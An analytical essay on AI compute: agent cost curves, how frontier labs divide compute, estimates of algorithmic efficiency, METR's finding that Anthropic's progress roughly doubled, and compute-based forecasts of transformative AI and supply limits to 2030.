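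If checking is free and an agent keeps trying until it succeeds, the agent costs less than a person when its success rate is higher than the cost of one attempt divided by the cost of the person. For example, if an attempt costs 1/32 as much as a person, the agent costs less if it succeeds more than once in 32 tries on average.

*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines this idea with Ord's half-life curve. Human cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's cost per success rises exponentially, so cheaper tokens hardly extend the range of tasks worth delegating. The result depends almost entirely on the curve, however. Here is the longest task worth delegating under each of the three curves from earlier sections, in multiples of the agent's 50 per cent horizon:

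| Success curve | Attempt costs 1/32 of a person | Attempt costs 1/320 of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 | 8 |
| Hamilton's curve (k = 0.6) | 15 | 34 |
| METR's curve (slope 0.81) | 69 | about 1,200 |

Nobody has data on tasks 1,200 times as long as an agent's horizon, so the last figure is not a forecast. It does show that the supposed limit comes from assuming a constant hazard, an assumption Ord has given up. The model's author also revised the model after comments from Ord. In practice, having to check 31 failures for every success would probably set a lower limit than any of these.

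In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether longer horizons simply reflect higher spending. If horizons and costs both triple each year, the cost of automating an hour of human work stays the same. If costs grow faster, agents become less competitive even as they become more capable. Ord notes that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Multiplied together, these make a 400-million-fold increase, while horizons grew only several thousandfold. Much cheaper computation has offset some of this increase, but Ord still found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially.

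METR's data also contain evidence against this. For tasks at each model's 50 per cent horizon, the cost of running an agent relative to paying a person has not risen across successive frontier models. Among tasks that models complete, longer ones cost no more relative to human work than shorter ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons have doubled about every three months.

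The capped figures are better evidence of whether the trend depends on spending, and they suggest that it mostly doesn't. Ord's concern still applies when someone pushes a model to its limit, where the last improvements cost the most. METR's tasks are also cheap to run compared with much research, and its agents did worse on the more expensive ones.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

Some people already use agents with little regard for price. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By then, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

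The highest bills now reach $23,000 a day, according to the account of OpenAI's 18 November report in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That would pay for about 1,000 of the 200-step runs in the worked bill, at $22 each. Over 250 working days, it would total $5.75 million, compared with $150,000 for somebody who spends $600 a day.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. Use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department.

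These sums are weaker evidence of value than they appear. OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use or charge them for it, so they have little reason to stop when another agent costs more than it is worth. The company's own cost per token is also presumably below its list price.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of that spending went on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is under $3 billion, or less than 19 per cent of revenue. Anthropic spent most of the rest on making better models, so its total compute spending is a poor measure of whether its current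 models pay for themselves.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than for the entire first half of the year. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

How other companies divide their compute is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers use for research, training and inference. Agents are one reason to expect the inference part to grow, and hardware and software are being adapted to them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

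Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. The estimate covers only one week at one company and depends on what counts as safety work. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, explains that outsiders could check the estimate only if Anthropic published its categories and let somebody rerun its classifier on a random sample.

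Research may take such a large share because faster researchers need more experiments. METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both labour and research compute:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, the factor is 2. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy the extra compute, and that AI's own share of the acceleration would then fall below half. These figures depend on assumed exponents for labour and compute, but more productive researchers do give a company a reason to buy more compute.

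That matters for proposals to control the pace of AI development by restricting compute. Anthropic has discussed reserving some compute for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents can use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Compute freed by such a limit can move to other work, as happened at OpenAI in August. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their share of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

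## How better algorithms reduce the compute needed

Developers can also get more out of the compute they already have, for example by improving the training data, network design or reinforcement learning methods. A forecast that leaves out these improvements will overstate the compute needed for further progress. The size of the overstatement depends on how fast the methods improve, which is hard to measure.

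### Holding capability fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute it took to reach a fixed level of capability in successive years. Newer models usually use both better methods and more compute, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two.

Anson Ho and colleagues attempted this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that:

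capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The paper estimates k from three generations of Llama, Meta's open models. Within a generation, Meta trained several sizes of model with the same methods and data, so compute should explain the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's score on the paper's scale, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

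With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

The estimate is very uncertain because k is in the exponent, where a small error has a large effect. Each generation of Llama gives a different answer:

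| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain (95% interval) | Compute after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. With it included, the range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. They also tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, and found a gain of about ninefold a year.

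The estimated savings also depend on which kind of performance is held fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, started from the Chinchilla scaling law and estimated that the compute needed for the same pretraining performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. This measure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. By Ho's formula, producing that lead through compute alone would have required about 80 times as much compute.

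Ho's measure overstates that saving because it counts only training compute. Since o3 reasons at length before it answers, it also needs more inference compute each time someone uses it.

### Catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

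A LessWrong commenter objects that the result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose the first model to reach some level used 10^26 FLOP when the best methods at the time needed only 3 × 10^25. If a rival reaches the same level a year later with 5 × 10^24, compute has fallen 20-fold, but the best methods have improved only sixfold. The 20-fold figure is the right one for predicting how soon others can match a particular model with little compute, but not for predicting progress at the frontier.

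Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also look like an efficiency gain. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is used to train a smaller one with only 10^24 FLOP, the smaller one seems 100 times as efficient. But the smaller model depends on the larger one, and training both took 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data for this reason, though outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled.

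### Effective compute

Better methods multiply with growth in hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. The fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI's Josh You found in Anthropic's compute spending is only a rough guide to the size of a training run, because the spending covers far more than single runs and a dollar buys more computation each year. Here is what happens if training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold:

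| Year | Physical compute (FLOP) | Gain in efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 6 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 36 | 5.8 × 10^28 |

Better methods account for 56 per cent of this growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that breaks down the sources of AI progress, puts their share at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent.

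The last figure in the table is the compute a developer would supposedly need to get the same result with year-0 methods. This figure would be hard to check by experiment, because the run would take 36 times the physical compute available that year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the run would also need about 440 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 times the central estimate of all usable human text.

### The models that used less than 10^26 FLOP

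On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

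"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. The new guess is 450 billion and 60 tokens. The usual rule for training compute gives:

old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

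new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A careful outsider therefore cut their estimate by a factor of four because of a single sentence from Anthropic. Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5 could be just as far off. A FLOP count also doesn't show how precise the operations were. Older chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform them 4.4 times as fast, so two runs with the same FLOP count can need very different amounts of hardware.

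The disclosure also affects estimates of efficiency, which rely on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those figures are four times too high for the newest models but correct for models from two years earlier, efficiency has improved 12-fold a year instead of sixfold. If they are too high by the same factor for every year, the trend doesn't change.

A fixed regulatory compute threshold misses more capable models as algorithms improve. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one that needed 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after about 15 months, so lowering the threshold tenfold doesn't help for long.

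Proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters have a similar problem, which worried backslashN. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, about 800 chips could achieve the same result in the same time, and they would be much easier to hide. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute it takes to reach the most dangerous capabilities, and estimates that matching the first Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with this year's better methods.

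### Improvements that need scale

The estimate of 800 chips assumes that better methods help a small run as much as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the progress so far has helped small runs less. The best example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows as runs get larger.

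This happens when a new method changes the exponent of the scaling law. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −0.10 with an old method and −0.12 with a new one, and the two perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. Then:

old-method compute needed to match the new method = C × (C / 10^18)^0.2

With 10^20 FLOP, the new method performs as well as the old one would with 2.5 times as much compute. With 10^26 FLOP, the multiple rises to 40. A university that tested the method on a small model would therefore see a useful but modest gain, and a frontier developer would get most of the benefit.

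Algorithmic progress therefore has no single rate, since the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't have enough data to test it, so their sixfold figure assumes the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that algorithmic progress might slow if regulation or limits on energy or chips stopped compute from growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple model:

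capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both equal 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400. The same paper offers a less pessimistic explanation for Gundlach's finding: researchers may have concentrated on methods for large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might find more improvements that work at the existing scale.

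Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence against the extreme case, since capability kept rising although most of its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But the company's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, and most of it went on research and development. Anthropic may have developed its better algorithms by running experiments with the compute it saved on final training runs.

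*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts time horizons with a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, a horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months. The model assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software without more hardware, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

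### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that possibility is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on training compute, staffing and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

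METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate of 1.9 times came from AECI scores, and other analyses of the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The figure fell from 1.9 for Claude models alone to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to prefer 1.9.

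METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

A sceptic looking only at the public models in the same chart could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gave several possible explanations for that jump in the spring. It was a single data point. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and may have just caught up. Mythos also cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. By Ho's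 formula, five times the compute is worth about half a year of normal progress, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the single-jump explanation no longer works once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a good reply if METR dated all the models the same way. If it used release dates for older models and the dates Anthropic finished them for newer ones, the newer models would appear months early and the recent trend would look too steep.

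### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates what the doubling would require. Better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra ultimately estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

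Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But such reports aren't worth much, because the developers in METR's 2025 study misjudged their own speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated a speed-up of only 1.6 times in engineering and 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall progress.

The table of effective compute is another reason for caution. In Ho's formula, doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute, from 24-fold to 576-fold. If physical compute still grows fourfold a year, efficiency would have to improve 144-fold a year, which is far outside even Ho's widest range. Either METR's estimate is too high, or a k taken from older Llama models no longer describes how capability grows, which is quite plausible given how much newer models gain from reinforcement learning.

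Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

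### Whether experiments will become the bottleneck

How long the acceleration can last depends largely on whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Cotra's square-root model it always can, but with diminishing returns. With the same compute, 100 times the labour gives ten times the progress, and progress has no upper limit as labour grows.

If every improvement needs a large test, the number of large tests a developer can run limits progress. Suppose a developer can run 100 a year, and one in ten finds something useful. Faster researchers can't run more tests, but they can choose better ones. Even if every test succeeded, progress would be only ten times as fast. Gundlach's finding makes this case more realistic, because small tests can miss the improvements that matter most at the frontier.

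METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered this bottleneck properly. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly from AI itself.

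If so, limiting the size of training runs would slow progress less than it seems. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to look for better training methods.

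## Forecasts of the total compute needed, and whether it can be supplied

Forecasters have usually predicted when a much more capable AI system will arrive by estimating how much compute it would take to train, then how soon a developer could get that much. The target is often "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters use a proxy for it. Older methods use the human brain or human writing, and newer ones use the length of tasks.

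### The brain and evolution

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was for years the best-known attempt to forecast how much compute transformative AI would need. Cotra treats compute as the key bottleneck to progress, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. The "anchors" are biological processes that produced intelligence and whose computation one can roughly estimate.

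The smallest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, then 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, comes to 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times as much, and the model was not transformative. Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than children and gave this anchor little weight.

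The largest anchor is evolution. Adding up the activity of every nervous system among our ancestors over about a billion years gives roughly 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between these two. They assume a neural network that needs about as much compute per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from:

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

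The most uncertain input is the number of seconds per example, meaning how long the model runs before it gets feedback. With 10^16 FLOP per second and 10^15 examples, feedback every second gives a total of 10^31 FLOP. Feedback once a year gives 3 × 10^38, or 30 million times as much. Cotra included both short and long feedback intervals. The evidence since then favours the lower end, because models trained mostly by predicting the next token can now finish tasks that take a person a week.

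Cotra's best-guess model gave about a 46 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050, according to a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. The main error was in its forecast of how fast compute would grow. A later review by John Crox, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

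That error matters a great deal. The comparison below shows how long a developer starting from 10^26 FLOP of effective compute would take to reach three possible requirements. The 24-fold yearly rate combines fourfold growth in physical compute with an estimated sixfold gain in efficiency.

| Requirement | Threefold growth a year | 24-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 10 years | 4 years |
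| 10^35 FLOP | 19 years | 7 years |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | 31 years | 11 years |

With fast growth, a requirement ten billion times larger adds only about seven years. But the bottom right figure holds only if physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year for 11 years, which would mean training runs of more than 10^32 FLOP, and nobody has a plausible plan for supplying that much compute.

### Writing that passes for a person's

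In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) base their method on pretraining loss rather than comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach. If a trained expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a person's, then the model can write scientific papers, however it does so. The compute needed to make them indistinguishable is an upper bound on the compute needed for the job, because a model might do the job well while still being easy to recognise.

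The reducible loss measures how much evidence an average token gives that a model wrote the text. A judge who reads on until sure will need about this many tokens:

tokens needed = s × ln(odds) / reducible loss

The odds express how sure the judge wants to be, and s is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The Chinchilla law gives the Chinchilla model a reducible loss of about 0.25 after 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training. At odds of 100 to 1, an ideal judge would recognise the model's writing after 18 tokens, and a human judge with an s of 50 would need about 920 tokens.

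To last for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the model needs a reducible loss 11 times lower. The steep compute-for-error relationship that critics cite then applies. With an exponent of 1/6, the compute rises by 11^6, or nearly two million times, to about 10^30 FLOP. Changing the length of the text or the skill of the judge moves that figure enormously:

| Length of text | Judge needs 50 times the ideal | Judge needs 10 times the ideal |
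|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 10^30 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 100,000 tokens | 10^36 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^40 FLOP |

Doubling the length multiplies the compute by 64. The right length is also not obvious, since a job can require a ten-word answer or a whole book.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* converts the bound into a date by adding projections of investment, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its default settings gave a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of those settings with predictions from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters themselves put the chance of that below 20 per cent, presumably because they didn't believe the model's other assumptions.

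The bound's main weakness today is that it relies on loss. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to get from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, so a model can become far more useful without getting much better at imitating human text. The bound may still be correct, but it is too loose to be much help. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the 10^30 in the example.

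### Extending the time-horizon trend

A forecaster can skip the question of total compute and simply extend METR's time horizons. The best models had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, and a working year is about 2,000 hours:

doublings needed = log2(2,000 / 40) = log2(50) ≈ 5.6

That takes 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, until the summer of 2028. It takes 40 months at the original doubling time of seven months, until early 2030.

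Progress has recently been faster than forecasts like this predicted. METR's first paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), started from o1's 39-minute horizon and projected a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1, in the second half of 2029. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also gives the end of 2029 at the long-run rate. A one-month horizon, about 167 hours of work, is now two doublings away, so models would reach it in early 2028 even at the old rate.

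A straight line on the chart assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, and a large part of that was probably compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore model what happens if compute slows down. They start with two assumptions:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

long-run growth rate of efficiency ∝ growth rate of compute for experiments

F can be any smooth function. The second assumption is the important one. Ideas get harder to find, so in this model researchers can keep up the pace only if they have ever more compute for experiments. If developers divide their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, and F is a power law, the result is simple:

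growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Some evidence supports the assumption that F is a power law. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, as a constant c would require. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods were the same. Ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long in both families. The gains looked slightly smaller for the largest models, and two families provide only limited evidence.

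The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which growth stays close to the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this assumption, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, they reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slower growth.

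The size of the slowdown depends on the forecast's assumptions. If human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If the gains from compute shrink as models get larger, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

Models reached roughly a one-week horizon in November 2026, well ahead of even the straight line. This is hard to explain with the forecasting model, because in its data for OpenAI, horizons and compute grew at almost the same rate. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, so compute should have grown about tenfold too. But Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grew threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Compute grew faster than spending because it became cheaper, but probably not tenfold.

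So something other than compute sped up. AI may be contributing more to research, in which case the key assumption is already failing. Or the shift to reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost, after which the old relationship would return. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled wasn't due until about 2028, so nobody has tested their main prediction yet.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

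The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes almost the opposite about research. In its model, AI speeds up progress by writing code and choosing experiments, and the faster progress makes the next AI better at both.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it no longer relied mainly on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now puts more weight on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. It wants to know when uplift will be high enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code.

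Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

That takes 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. But the starting value is hard to measure. The top of the range in a METR study is an uplift of 1.2, and METR considers that range too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months and a date in 2029.

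In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the group's forecast much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means that a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

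The group changed its mind because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Its new view therefore relies heavily on a single, very uncertain assessment of one company. It published quickly and says there may be errors in the modelling, though it doubts they would change the conclusion.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 had, mainly because of changes to the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for publishing these changes, but the 2027 forecast will probably change again.

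The disagreement with Whitfill and colleagues is mostly about whether better researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If they can't, the supply of chips and power determines the pace of progress. Otherwise, a slowdown in supply matters less and might come too late to have much effect.

### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) is still the most detailed study of what the world could supply. It estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

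| Constraint | Expected supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in the computation | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

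The power estimate starts from Llama's 16,000 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030. It also expected 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long, which makes a factor of 24 altogether:

power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

That is less than 1 per cent of US generating capacity, but more than almost any single power station produces. A developer would have to draw on the grid, build its own plants or spread the run over several sites.

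The range for data is wide because nobody knows how much images, video and sound can add to text. Epoch AI guessed that they might triple the supply.

Delays also constrain training, because a network's layers have to run one after another and each update to the parameters has to wait for the previous one. Passing data between chips adds to the wait. A developer can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update. A bigger model then needs more updates in a row, and buying more chips doesn't let those updates run at the same time. This limit shouldn't matter before 2030.

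Epoch AI broadly kept to this view in 2025. Its *AI in 2030* argues that compute, data, power and investment can all keep growing to the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are shortages of chips or energy, tighter regulation and a loss of investor confidence.

But longer training runs, which have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, will soon stop adding to it. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers who started later could use better methods and chips. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months in about 2027. Training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Without the contribution from longer runs, it would have grown only about threefold a year (5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9).

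### What companies have built

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI projected in June that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, compared with 100,000 for the largest data centre in September 2024. Over that period, the record doubled about every seven months.

A site that size could do a 10^27 FLOP run, twice the size of Grok 4's, in about 26 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. In early 2025 such a run would have been a serious sacrifice. Transformer quotes an estimate that it would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. Yet the record for a known training run hasn't moved, and most of Anthropic's models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers evidently have better uses for the hardware at the moment, such as experiments and serving customers. (They may also have done larger runs without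 telling anyone.)

The sites under construction suggest slower growth. The largest one due by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That would mean the capacity of the largest site doubles about every ten months after Colossus 2. If the seven-month trend continued, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 6.5 million H100s by then. Companies could still announce new sites or expand old ones, but they don't have long, because even a fast gigawatt-scale project takes one to two years.

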